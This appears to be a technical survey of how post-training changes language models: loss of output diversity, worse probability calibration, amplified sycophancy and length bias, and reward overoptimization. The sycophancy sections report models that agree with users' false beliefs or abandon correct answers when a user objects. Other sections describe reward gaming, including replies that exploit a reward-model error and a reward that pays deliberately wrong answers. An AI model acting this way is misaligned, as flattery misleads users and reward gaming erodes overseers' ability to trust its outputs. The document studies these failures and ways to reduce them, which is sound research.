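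### What base models already favor

All these percentages are relative to the base model's variety, which depends on the prompt. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, asked base models to complete the sentence "time is …" as a metaphor. With a plain introduction, Llama 3.1 8B compared time to many things, from a rubber band to a worm. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." in front, it called time a river in 87 percent of its completions. Olmo 3 and Qwen3 called it a thief in 85 and 76 percent, respectively.

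A likely reason is that a bare sentence given to a base model could come from many kinds of document, and a helpful opening rules most of them out. SFT has a similar effect on every prompt, so some of the variety lost at that stage may be lost because the model is trained to write a particular kind of text.

Fortier and colleagues then tested what SFT data can add. They fine-tuned the Llama base model on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none of them about the five topics in the test. For four of the topics, the model's outputs still converged on one image. They then added one metaphor per topic to the training data. When that metaphor used the model's most common image, the image appeared in 48 to 92 percent of outputs. When it used the sixth most common image, that image appeared in only 1 to 12 percent. Metaphors based on food, such as time as a sandwich, had no effect.

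They conclude that SFT can amplify a preference the model already has but cannot introduce a new one. This is too strong, since five to seven repetitions of a food metaphor for time were enough to teach it, and real datasets contain thousands of similar examples. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) cites Hamilton and Mimno, who traced a stock story element, a character called Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in an open model's post-training data. Llama's favorite image also often changed between the base model and its tuned versions, so post-training does more than expose a fixed preference.

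Fortier and colleagues also compared answers to 100 open-ended requests at each post-training stage of Olmo 3 and Tülu 3. After SFT, a model's answers to the same request read like paraphrases of each other, and DPO and RLVR made them only slightly more alike, so little variety remained for preference training to remove. Mostly the same requests produced the most uniform answers at every stage. The comparison left out the base models, so it doesn't show how much variety SFT had removed.

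### Recovering variety by prompting

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, verbalized sampling, requires no training. The user asks, for example, for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, rather than for one joke. Zhang and colleagues reason that a collapsed model gives the most typical response to any request. Such a model may repeat the same joke every time it is asked for one, but its most typical response to a request for a distribution of jokes is a varied list, which should resemble the range the model learned in pretraining. Users can increase the variety further by asking for only improbable answers.

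In creative writing, verbalized sampling produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as direct requests and raised human ratings by 25.7 percent. In one comparison, it recovered 66.8 percent of the base model's diversity. The gains were larger for more capable models. Zhang and colleagues report no loss of factual accuracy or safety, but quality fell when they asked for too many answers at once.

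These results show that a good deal of variety can survive post-training, which qualifies Karouzos and colleagues' conclusion that changes at inference time alone cannot solve the problem. The only such change they tested was suppressing the reasoning. Verbalized sampling replaces the original prompt with one whose typical response contains several answers, but it doesn't widen the distribution of answers to the original prompt.

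Asking for probabilities may not be what makes verbalized sampling increase variety. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the original verbalized sampling prompt with a plain request to list all the answers, on simple questions with many possible answers. With up to 100 answers allowed, GPT-4o's coverage score was 92.8 percent with the plain request and 77.6 percent with verbalized sampling. For Llama 8B, the scores were 92.4 and 89.3 percent. The large gains over asking for one answer at a time therefore probably come largely from asking for a list, which makes a plain list request the relevant baseline.

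Verbalized sampling also keeps no record of earlier requests, so a thousand users can still receive the same five jokes. Mozo Quesada and colleagues address this for the names of fictional characters. Their method has a model write a story with blanks for the names, then propose several sets of names with probabilities. A program counts the names used so far and favors sets with less common ones. Across 20 models, the chance that two randomly chosen characters share a name fell from 7.3 to 0.4 percent, which raises the effective number of names from about 14 to 250. Verbalized sampling within the two-step process accounted for most of the improvement. Banning overused names worked poorly because the models began to overuse others. The study covers only names, and a model could vary those while repeating the same plot.

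Thennal and Hatzel found that raising the sampling temperature, which flattens the next-token probabilities, did not make stories much more varied, and neither did instructions about what to avoid.

### Changing the model or its training

A developer with access to the base model can combine its predictions with the tuned model's while generating text. Peeperkorn and colleagues' method, conformative decoding, averages the two models' log-probabilities for the next token and considers only tokens to which the tuned model gives a reasonably high probability. If the base model gives two tokens probabilities of 60% and 40%, and the tuned model gives them 92% and 8%, the combined probabilities are about 80% and 20%. In their story experiments, variety increased modestly for most models without a loss of quality, although the results for Llama 3.1 8B were mixed. The method requires running both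 models for every token.

Training can also reward variety directly, as MARA does by leveling the rewards of good replies. Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO), by Lanchantin and colleagues, changes the preference pairs instead. It selects pairs by both rarity and quality, according to Mozo Quesada and colleagues. A good but unusual answer can therefore be the preferred one, which counteracts typicality bias at the point where it enters the data.

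DivPO needs a measure of rarity, and Karouzos and colleagues' results show why the choice of measure matters. If rarity means unusual wording, a model could satisfy the method by rewording the same idea. DivPO also doesn't change the SFT stage. Where SFT removed most of the variety, as in the Think line, developers would do better to start with broader examples, because DivPO selects among the model's own answers and can only favor rare ones that the model still produces.

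## Loss of calibrated probabilities

Reward maximization narrows a model's outputs and changes what their probabilities mean. Likelihood training encourages a model to match the true probabilities, but reward maximization pushes it to give the best available answer as often as possible, even when that answer is uncertain.

Suppose a model is given many questions that it can't tell apart, each with the same two answers, A and B. A is right for 70 percent of the questions and B for the other 30 percent, and the model initially assigns them those probabilities. If a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, their expected rewards are 0.7 and 0.3. Tilting at β = 0.1 multiplies A's odds of 7 to 3 by exp(0.4/0.1), or about 55, which raises A's probability to 99.2 percent.

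The tilted model's sampled answers are more accurate. They are right almost 70 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for the original model, which often gave B. But A is still wrong for three questions in ten, even though the tilted model gives it a probability of 99.2 percent. The table repeats the calculation for other levels of uncertainty.

| Chance that A is right | A's probability after tilting, β = 1 | A's probability after tilting, β = 0.1 |
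|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 65% | 92% |
| 70% | 78% | 99.2% |
| 90% | 95% | 99.996% |

Tilting keeps the rows in order, so a developer could still use the new probabilities to find the answers most likely to be wrong, but not to tell how likely they are to be wrong.

### Measuring calibration

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Evaluators sort a model's answers into bins by confidence, often ten of them, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that are right. ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

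ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |share right − average confidence|

Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90 percent confidence, of which 48 are right, and 40 answers with 60 percent confidence, of which 24 are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.10 and 0. The expected calibration error (ECE) weights each gap by its share of the answers, so it is 0.06. In the example with A and B, the ECE for answer A rises from 0 to 0.29.

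A low ECE does not guarantee useful confidence scores. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that a model can push its ECE toward zero by giving every answer the same confidence, equal to its overall accuracy. The Brier score penalizes this. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. It depends only on the order of the scores, so the tilting in the table would not change it.

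### Before and after tuning

The best-known early evidence comes from GPT-4. In 2023, OpenAI reported that the model's expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.007 before post-training to 0.074 after it, on a subset of the multiple-choice questions in MMLU. Few developers have published such results since. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results.

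Current measurements therefore come mainly from open models. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six base models and their tuned versions on MMLU. They prompted each tuned model twice, once in the plain format used for the base model and once in the chat format, which marks the user's and the assistant's turns. The table shows the ECE of the probabilities the models gave the four answer options.

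| Model | Base | Tuned, plain format | Tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

On average, tuning added 0.131 to the expected calibration error (ECE) and the chat format added another 0.027. Accuracy rose by 4.8 points over the same two steps.

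Tuning can also make sampled answers less informative about a model's uncertainty. Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 Base and Llama 2 Chat in *Mapping from Meaning*. They drew 12 answers to each trivia question and treated wide differences in meaning among the answers as a sign of uncertainty. They scored this signal by AUROC, which measures how well it separates right from wrong answers, not whether the probabilities are accurate. With a single wording of each question, the AUROC was 0.875 for the base model and 0.792 for the chat model. Spreading the 12 answers over six paraphrases hardly changed the base model's score (0.881) but raised the chat model's to 0.836. The chat model's answers to one wording were thus more uniform than its knowledge justified, and paraphrasing revealed some of the hidden uncertainty.

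### Probabilities, frequencies and words

Evaluators can measure a model's confidence from its token probabilities, from how often it gives the same answer in repeated samples, or from a number or phrase it writes. Token probabilities and sampled frequencies agree for a one-token answer at a temperature of 1, but they can differ when the model reasons before answering. After a long argument for one answer, the answer token may have a probability near 1, even if ten separate attempts reach three different answers.

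A model's stated confidence can be poorly calibrated even when its token probabilities are well calibrated. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models each MMLU option in turn and asked whether it was correct. For the base version of Llama 3.1 70B, the ECE was 0.03 for the probability of the token "true" and 0.17 for the percentages the model wrote. For the tuned version in chat format, the figures were 0.11 and 0.41. Some earlier studies found that stated confidence was better calibrated than token probabilities in tuned models, so neither can safely replace the other.

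The same experiment shows that a low ECE can be misleading. The base version of Gemma 3 4B had an ECE of only 0.02 for the "true" token, but its Brier score was 0.188. Assigning every option a probability of 25 percent would score 0.1875, so Gemma's probabilities were almost useless for telling right options from wrong ones.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that a model's confidence depends on who appears to have given the answer. They placed the same answer in either the assistant's turn or the user's turn, then asked the model how confident it was. When the answer was in the assistant's turn, stated percentages averaged 18 points higher, and ratings on a scale from "very low" to "very high" were the equivalent of 27 points higher. Presenting the model's answer as the user's is therefore an easy way to reduce overconfidence, and it lowered the ECE of stated percentages by 0.18 on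 average. However, three-quarters of the options in this test were wrong, so anything that lowered confidence in all of them would have reduced the ECE.

### Describing a distribution and sampling from it

When a question has no single right answer, users may want a model to give each answer at a specified rate. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, gave GPT-4o a distribution in the prompt and asked for one draw, repeating each request 200 times at temperature 1. When the prompt called for A 70 percent of the time and B 30 percent, the model answered A every time. When they swapped the percentages, it answered B every time, so the instruction affected which option it chose but did not produce a mixture. When they asked for a number from 1 to 5 with equal probabilities, 94.3 percent of the answers were the same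 number.

The model's logits, the scores from which it computes token probabilities, show how extreme this is. The difference between two logits is the natural logarithm of the odds, so a 70/30 split requires a gap of 0.85. GPT-4o's gap on that prompt was 14.75, or odds of about 2.5 million to 1. Without the instruction about percentages, the gap was 6.5. Across four non-uniform targets, the gap ranged from 3.75 to more than 16. Raising the temperature shrinks the gap, but getting a 70/30 split on that prompt would require a temperature of about 17, and the highest available setting was 2.

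GPT-4o could describe the same distributions accurately. In a test of five target distributions, its single draws had an average total variation distance of 0.52 from the target. Asking for a list of 20 draws, or for the probabilities themselves, reduced the distance to 0.03. This is a weak test of knowledge because the prompt stated the distribution. The lists were also in nearly the same order each time, which suggests that the model composes a list with suitable proportions instead of making 20 independent draws.

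A survey experiment is harder because the model has to supply the distribution itself. Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer 100 Pew poll questions as 100 different people, described by traits such as age, income and party. They repeated some combinations of person and question 50 times, and 57 percent of these produced the same answer every time. The combined answers had a distance of 0.46 from the real poll results. Asking the model once for the distribution of answers, much like verbalized sampling, reduced this distance to 0.22. Shuffling the options and rewording the questions between calls, while still collecting one answer per simulated person, reduced it from 0.46 to 0.36.

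The title's "cannot" is too strong for some newer models. Asked for a random number from 1 to 100, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 47 in all 200 calls, but GPT-5.4's most common answer, 73, made up only 11 percent of its answers. On the 70/30 prompt, GPT-5.4 gave its more common answer 77 percent of the time, though it still did poorly on targets with five options.

### How much damage each stage does

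Jang and colleagues also ran their sampling test on each stage of OLMo 2 7B. The average distance from the target was 0.236 for the base model, 0.321 after SFT, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after RLVR. SFT and DPO increased the distance by about the same amount, although DPO's effect without prior SFT can't be inferred from these figures. The distance can also increase without preference training. For Mistral 7B v0.3, it rose from 0.20 in the base model to 0.45 after tuning, and public descriptions of that tuning mention SFT but no RLHF.

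To separate the effects of the weights and the prompt format, they kept the prompt fixed and applied varying fractions of the weight change between a base model and its tuned version. For Qwen2.5 7B, the distance rose steadily from 0.198 with none of the change to 0.459 with all of it. It was 0.540 when the tuned model used its chat format. Most of the damage therefore comes from the change in weights, which matches the MMLU results.

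SFT can damage calibration despite using the log loss, because a model trained on examples that give one confident answer to every question learns to do the same, whether or not it knows the answer. Further training on ordinary data doesn't do this. A version of Qwen2.5 7B with additional pretraining, mostly on code, had a distance of 0.168, slightly better than the original base model's 0.203.

DPO may harm calibration more than SFT does on questions with right answers. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) measures calibration on answers grouped by meaning, and finds that the DPO version of Mistral 7B was significantly miscalibrated, while the base and SFT versions were better calibrated. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports that first-token probabilities become sharper at every stage through SFT, DPO and RLVR. This is weaker evidence of harm, because sharper probabilities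 are appropriate if accuracy rises equally.

Results from RLVR show why accuracy matters when interpreting calibration error. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with GRPO. Across five test sets, accuracy rose from 49.0 to 60.4 percent and the ECE of the answers' probabilities fell from 0.311 to 0.248. But when they counted only the bins where confidence exceeded accuracy, the error rose from 0.312 to 0.362, which means the model's overconfidence was more severe where it occurred.

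A bad reward does not always measurably harm calibration. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) rewarded Qwen3-8B for agreeing with planted wrong answers. The model's ECE on MMLU questions rose from 0.097 to 0.103, which is not statistically significant. The training lasted only 750 steps, and the model often resisted the wrong answers at the start.

### Repairing calibration

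The easiest repair is to correct the model's probabilities afterward, without changing the model. Sahoo used 200 questions with known answers to fit a formula that converts the model's probabilities for the four options into better calibrated ones. On 800 other questions, this reduced ECE by 40 to 64 percent for the three models in the study. The method needs labeled questions similar to those the model will be used on.

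Another way to restore calibration is a further round of likelihood training. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) started with Qwen3-4B, which had already gone through reinforcement learning, and fine-tuned it on seven tasks and on yes-or-no questions about whether its own answers were correct. SFT reduced the average ECE from 0.163 to 0.034 and raised AUROC from 0.806 to 0.879. They report that training with GRPO and DPO on the same data made confidence less reliable.

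The effect on accuracy depended on the choice of SFT examples. Training on the original solutions to grade-school mathematics problems lowered accuracy from 92.5 to 83.1 percent, while training on the model's own correct solutions raised it to 94.6 percent. Better calibration also helped the model decide when to look up sources. When it did so only for trivia questions on which it had low confidence, it achieved 95 percent of the possible accuracy gain with 58 percent of the lookups.

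Developers can also keep reinforcement learning and change the reward. The model writes an answer and a confidence c between 0 and 1, and receives

reward = correct − (c − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score. If the answer has a chance p of being right, the average reward is highest at c = p, where it equals p². In the example with A and B, answering A with 70 percent confidence earns 0.49 on average, and answering B with 30 percent confidence earns 0.09. The model can therefore always give the better answer and still express its uncertainty. This repairs only the stated confidence, because the probability of answer A itself can still rise to nearly 100 percent.

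Giving the Brier term too much weight can reward deliberately wrong answers. With the Brier term alone, answering A with 70 percent confidence earns −0.21 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns a perfect score of 0. If the Brier term counts double, an answer with probability p of being correct earns at most p(2p − 1) on average. This is negative when p is below one-half, so a deliberate error scores higher on hard questions. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, using Qwen2.5 3B on DeepMath, a set of mathematics problems, and on HotpotQA, a reading test from which they had removed some of the sources. The table shows accuracy.

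| Reward | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 21.0% | 41.9% |
| Brier only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness and double Brier | 53.0% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| Correctness and Brier | 63.2% | 20.3% | 39.8% |

On HotpotQA, double weighting did proportionally more harm on hard questions, as the formula predicts. On another mathematics dataset it did almost no harm, so a bad incentive does not always change behavior within one training run.

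Tan and colleagues connect these rewards to a scoring system that Kalai and colleagues proposed for tests. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a confidence threshold. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so answering has a higher expected score than "I don't know" only if the chance of being right is above 75 percent. Averaging this system over all thresholds, with greater weight on low ones, gives the combined correctness and Brier reward.

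Even the balanced reward can reduce accuracy somewhat. In Ma and colleagues' mathematics tests, the model trained with it had an ECE of 0.139 for stated confidence, compared with 0.372 for a GRPO model whose answers also included a confidence level. Its average accuracy was 56.5 percent, compared with 57.4 percent for the GRPO model, but the gap was larger on the 2024 AIME, a high-school competition, where the two models scored 32.8 and 40.0 percent.

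Ma and colleagues attribute the loss of calibration to a conflict between accuracy and calibration during training. In an overconfident model, updates that raise accuracy also tend to raise confidence, so lowering the confidence works against them. Their method, DCPO, has the model write its confidence after its answer and rewards the two parts separately. The target confidence combines whether that answer was right with the share of right answers among eight samples for the same question, which is a steadier signal than a single success or failure. DCPO achieved an average accuracy of 60.8 percent and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.128.

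## Sycophancy, length and other amplified rater biases

Preference training can turn a slight preference among raters into a strong tendency in the model. One example is typicality bias, the preference for familiar wording, and the same mathematics applies to any other trait raters favor. The most studied of these traits is sycophancy, in which a model agrees with or flatters users even when this makes its answers less accurate.

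Suppose a user states a false belief. The reference model agrees 30 percent of the time and otherwise corrects the user, and 55 percent of raters prefer an agreeing reply to a correction. Agreement then has a Bradley–Terry score 0.2 higher than correction, so tilting the reference model by these scores multiplies its odds of agreeing by exp(0.2/β).

| β | Replies that agree with the false belief |
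|---|---|
| Reference model | 30% |
| 1 | 34% |
| 0.1 | 76% |
| 0.05 | 96% |
| 0.01 | Almost 100% |

The general rule concerns the average of any trait g under the tilted distribution. As 1/β grows,

rate of change of average g = Cov(g, r)

The covariance is the average of g times r, minus the product of their averages. It is positive when replies with more of the trait tend to have higher rewards. The rule can be derived by raising 1/β by a tiny amount δ, which changes each reply's probability by δ times that probability times the reply's reward minus the average reward. Multiplying these changes by g and adding them up gives δ times the covariance. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove the rule and apply it to agreement with false beliefs.

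For a trait that a reply either has or lacks, the covariance is

p(1 − p) × (average reward with the trait − average reward without it)

where p is the share of replies with the trait. In the example it starts at 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.042, which matches the rise of about 4 points at β = 1. Shapira and colleagues note that the effect nearly vanishes if the model is already sure of the facts, because p is then close to zero. That protection is limited. A model that starts by agreeing once in a thousand replies would still do so less than 1 percent of the time at β = 0.1, but almost always at β = 0.01.

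### From biased comparisons to a sycophantic model

The covariance formula takes the reward as given. To find where a reward for agreement comes from, Shapira and colleagues compare pairs of replies in which one agrees with the user's false belief and the other corrects it. For each pair, they take the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing reply, then average across pairs. If the Bradley–Terry model holds and comparisons are unlimited, this average equals the mean reward for agreement minus the mean reward for correction. If the model fits poorly, the average guarantees a positive difference only when it exceeds a margin that depends on the misfit.

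Corrections can earn a higher average reward than agreeing replies even when raters prefer agreement most of the time. Suppose nine-tenths of the agreeing replies win 70 percent of their comparisons with corrections, and the rest win only once in 10,000. Agreeing replies then win 63 percent of these comparisons overall, but their average log-odds of winning are −0.16, so their average reward is lower.

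The average gap predicts whether agreement rises or falls only when optimization is weak. Suppose the reference model agrees half the time, and every agreeing reply has a reward of 1. Nine in ten corrections have a reward of 0, and the tenth is excellent, with a reward of 3. Corrections average only 0.3, so agreement rises at first, to 55 percent at β = 2. As β falls further, the exponential weighting increasingly favors the excellent corrections, and agreement drops to 48 percent at β = 1 and 15 percent at β = 0.5.

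Raters may favor agreement because they find it more supportive or because they share the user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the replies. They cite Sharma and colleagues, who found that people were more likely to prefer replies that matched a user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness.

To see how common the problem is, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions to which a user had added a mistaken guess or an unjustified objection. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 agreeing replies and 64 corrections, then scored the replies with public reward models trained on human comparisons. Agreement had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts. They then drew several replies from a separate SFT model and kept the one with the highest reward. As they drew more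 replies, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had the higher average reward and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. Training the same SFT model with PPO also made it more sycophantic.

The 30 to 40 percent figure is less certain than the direction of the effect. The agreeing and correcting replies came from different instructions, and Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or tone, so style may explain some of the reward gap.

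Their proposed correction subtracts a penalty λ from the reward of every reply that agrees with a false belief:

λ = β log (average of exp(r/β) among agreeing replies / the same average among corrections)

If the formula gives a negative number, the penalty is zero. Both averages are over the reference model's replies. In the opening example, λ is 0.2, which keeps agreement at 30 percent for every β. The corrected distribution is the closest in KL divergence to the ordinary RLHF target among all distributions that do not increase agreement.

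The correction remains theoretical. It requires a detector of agreement that still works while a model is trained against it, and someone who knows which beliefs are false. If the reference model is already sycophantic, the correction also leaves that sycophancy in place, which would be a serious limitation.

### Sycophancy after supervised fine-tuning

There is good evidence that it often is. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy at each stage of three open model families. They used three tests:

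- SycEval measures how often a model abandons a correct answer to a mathematical or medical question when the user objects.
- The Perez test measures how often a model sides with a user's stated opinion on politics, philosophy or language research. A score of 50 percent is neutral.
- ELEPHANT measures social sycophancy in personal advice, such as validating the user's feelings, avoiding direct guidance or accepting a doubtful premise.

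The table gives the scores in percent, with higher scores meaning more sycophancy. SmolLM3's preference training used a method related to DPO, and the other two models' training used DPO itself.

| Test | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| SycEval | Olmo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
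| Perez | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Perez | Olmo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Perez | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| ELEPHANT | Olmo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

In all nine cases, the SFT model scored at least 92 percent as high as the preference-trained model. Preference training raised the score in four cases, by 4.2 points on average, and three of those increases were in Olmo 3. The average change across all nine cases was 0.3 points, because the increases and decreases nearly canceled.

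The 92 percent figure compares score levels, which makes preference training's contribution look smaller than its share of the increase. Tülu 3's score on the Perez test rose by 19.9 points between the base model and the end of DPO, and DPO supplied 7.2 of those points, or 36 percent. Olmo 3's largest rise on the same test, 11.7 points, came from RLVR, after preference training had ended.

Yang and colleagues also looked for the source in the training data. They found the direction in each model's activations that separates agreeing answers from disagreeing ones, and measured how strongly each dataset activated it. In all three families, the four highest-scoring datasets were SFT datasets, and SFT involved 7 to 43 times as many examples as preference training. This evidence is weaker than the benchmark scores, because example counts don't reflect how differently the two losses use the examples,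 and the preferred answers scored higher on average than the rejected ones in all three families. Adding the direction to Olmo 3's activations also hardly made its answers more sycophantic.

The benchmarks show at which training stage these models became sycophantic, but they can't show where the sycophancy originally came from, because preference-trained models wrote much of the SFT data.

### Neutral-looking pairs that make a model give in

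*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* found a much larger effect of DPO on Olmo 3. The researchers asked 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study could answer correctly, then objected with one of 11 messages, such as "Are you sure?". Olmo 3 switched to a wrong answer 12.5 percent of the time after SFT, 31.6 percent after DPO and 33.0 percent after RLVR.

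This had no obvious source in the preference data. Only 4 percent of the pairs were multi-turn conversations. A search found 11 pairs in which the user corrected a fact, and none rewarded giving in. An AI judge found agreement with the user about equally rare in the preferred and rejected answers. When exactly one answer in a pair endorsed a false premise, that answer was preferred only 10.6 percent of the time. The data therefore lacked the direct reward for agreement that Shapira and colleagues describe.

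The explanation appears to be which models wrote the answers. The researchers retrained Olmo 3 on pairs from different teachers and measured how often the teachers and the resulting student gave in.

| Writer of preferred answers | Writer of rejected answers | Student gives in |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (gives in 13.6%) | Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | 38.1% |
| Qwen3-4B (6.7%) | Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | 28.0% |
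| Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | 15.8% |
| Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | 0.6% |

Across 15 such pairs of teachers, the logarithm of the ratio between their rates accounted for 76 percent of the variation in the students. This fits the form of the DPO loss. If one model writes every preferred answer and another writes every rejected one, the reward that best explains the labels is

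log [probability under the preferred writer / probability under the rejected writer]

Training rewards anything the preferred writer does more often than the rejected one, whether or not it improves the answer. The student can also end up doing it more than the preferred writer, as models did with bold headings in Geng and colleagues' experiment. In the first row of the table, the student gives in almost three times as often as the more sycophantic teacher.

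SFT on the preferred answers alone raised the rate from 12.5 to 21.3 percent, less than half of DPO's increase. Six other losses that contrast preferred and rejected answers raised the rate to between 32 and 45 percent, so the problem is not specific to DPO.

It is still unclear how ordinary answers pass on a tendency to give in. Removing up to 60,000 of the most suspicious pairs did not reduce the tendency, so the signal seems to be spread thinly across the whole dataset. The teachers also differ in general ability. The student in the last row of the table hardly ever gave in, but its accuracy on the full question set fell from 56 to 39 percent, partly because many of its answers contained no readable choice.

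### How both findings can hold

The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Both found that sycophancy under objections rose at the DPO stage in Olmo 3 and fell in Tülu 3. As the table shows, the size of the change depends on whether the objection is vague or specific. A vague objection only states or implies that the answer is wrong, while a specific one names a wrong answer.

| Model | Objection | After SFT | After DPO |
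|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | Vague | 12.5% | 31.6% |
| Olmo 3 7B | Specific | 97.5% | 96.7% |
| Olmo 3 7B | SycEval | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| Tülu 3 8B | Vague | 11.4% | 7.0% |
| Tülu 3 8B | Specific | 71.4% | 61.2% |
| Tülu 3 8B | SycEval | 50.9% | 45.1% |

After SFT, Olmo 3 already gave in to nearly every specific objection, so DPO could hardly increase how often it did so. The increase after DPO was large only under mild pressure. SycEval's objections escalate from a simple challenge to arguments and citations, which may be why DPO has less room to affect its scores.

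The choice of pairs explains the difference between the models. Half of Olmo 3's main preference data paired a strong model's answer with a weak model's, whereas Tülu 3's pairs came from a mixed pool. When the researchers retrained Tülu 3's SFT model on pairs generated by Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B, it gave in to vague objections 27.0 percent of the time. DPO can therefore raise or lower sycophancy in the same SFT model, depending on which models generated the answers.

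A third study, *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), points to a similar division between the stages. It tracked the internal features that distinguish sycophantic answers from others. SFT changed those features substantially, while training on a reward mostly kept them and changed how often or how strongly the model used them.

None of this shows how much human raters contribute. AI judges or simple heuristics chose the winners in most of the preference pairs used to train Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, so the effect Shapira and colleagues predict could be larger in a model trained mainly on human comparisons.

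### Length

Raters' slight preference for longer replies is easier to study than sycophancy because length is easy to measure. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained Llama 7B models with PPO on three preference datasets: human ratings of long answers (WebGPT), votes on technical answers (Stack), and automatically generated preferences about dialogue (RLCD). On WebGPT, average reply length rose from 100 to 230 tokens.

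To find out how much of the improvement in reward came from length, they sorted replies into groups 20 tokens wide and compared rewards within each group before and after training. Improvement within a group can't be due to length. They also ran PPO with a reward based only on how close a reply was to a target length. The table shows win rates against the SFT model, judged by language models instead of humans.

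| Dataset | Share of reward gain due to length | Win rate, learned reward | Win rate, length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 98% | 58% | 56% |
| RLCD | 73% | 63% | 64% |
| Stack | 47% | 58% | 59% |

A reward based only on length did about as well as a learned one. The judges' preference for longer answers may explain some of this, but probably not all. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight SFT answers gave 141 tokens and a win rate of 48 percent, while training on the length reward gave only 118 tokens but a win rate of 56 percent. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discourages padding with repetition, so the model has to lengthen its answers by being more descriptive.

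Changes to PPO did not solve the problem. Tripling the KL weight shortened WebGPT answers to 120 tokens, but they won only 45 percent of comparisons with answers from ordinary PPO. Balancing the preference data, so that the longer reply won no more often than the shorter one, removed the correlation between reward and length on WebGPT. But it also lowered the reward model's accuracy from 61.5 to 52.6 percent, barely above chance, which shows that the model had learned little about raters' preferences apart from length.

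A newer approach estimates how a reward model's scores depend on length and corrects for it. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports higher win rates after controlling for length, and shorter outputs in most cases. The corrected model became less accurate on pairs where raters chose the longer reply and more accurate where they chose the shorter one. The drop is not necessarily a bad sign, since a model that ranked replies purely by length would get every pair right where raters chose the longer reply.

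### Reward overoptimization

A learned reward can also mispredict what raters prefer. Under strong optimization, true quality may then fall while the learned reward is still rising, which researchers call reward overoptimization. If the trait g in the covariance formula is true quality, the formula implies that quality improves while its covariance with the learned reward among the model's current replies is positive, and declines once that covariance turns negative.

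Suppose 70 percent of the reference model's replies are ordinary, with a true quality and a learned reward of 0. Another 29.9 percent are good, with a true quality and a learned reward of 1. The other 0.1 percent exploit an error in the reward model, with a true quality of −1 but a learned reward of 2.

| β | Learned reward | True quality | Replies that exploit the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.1% |
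| 1 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 1.8% |
| 0.2 | 1.32 | 0.33 | 33% |
| 0.1 | 1.99 | −0.97 | 99% |

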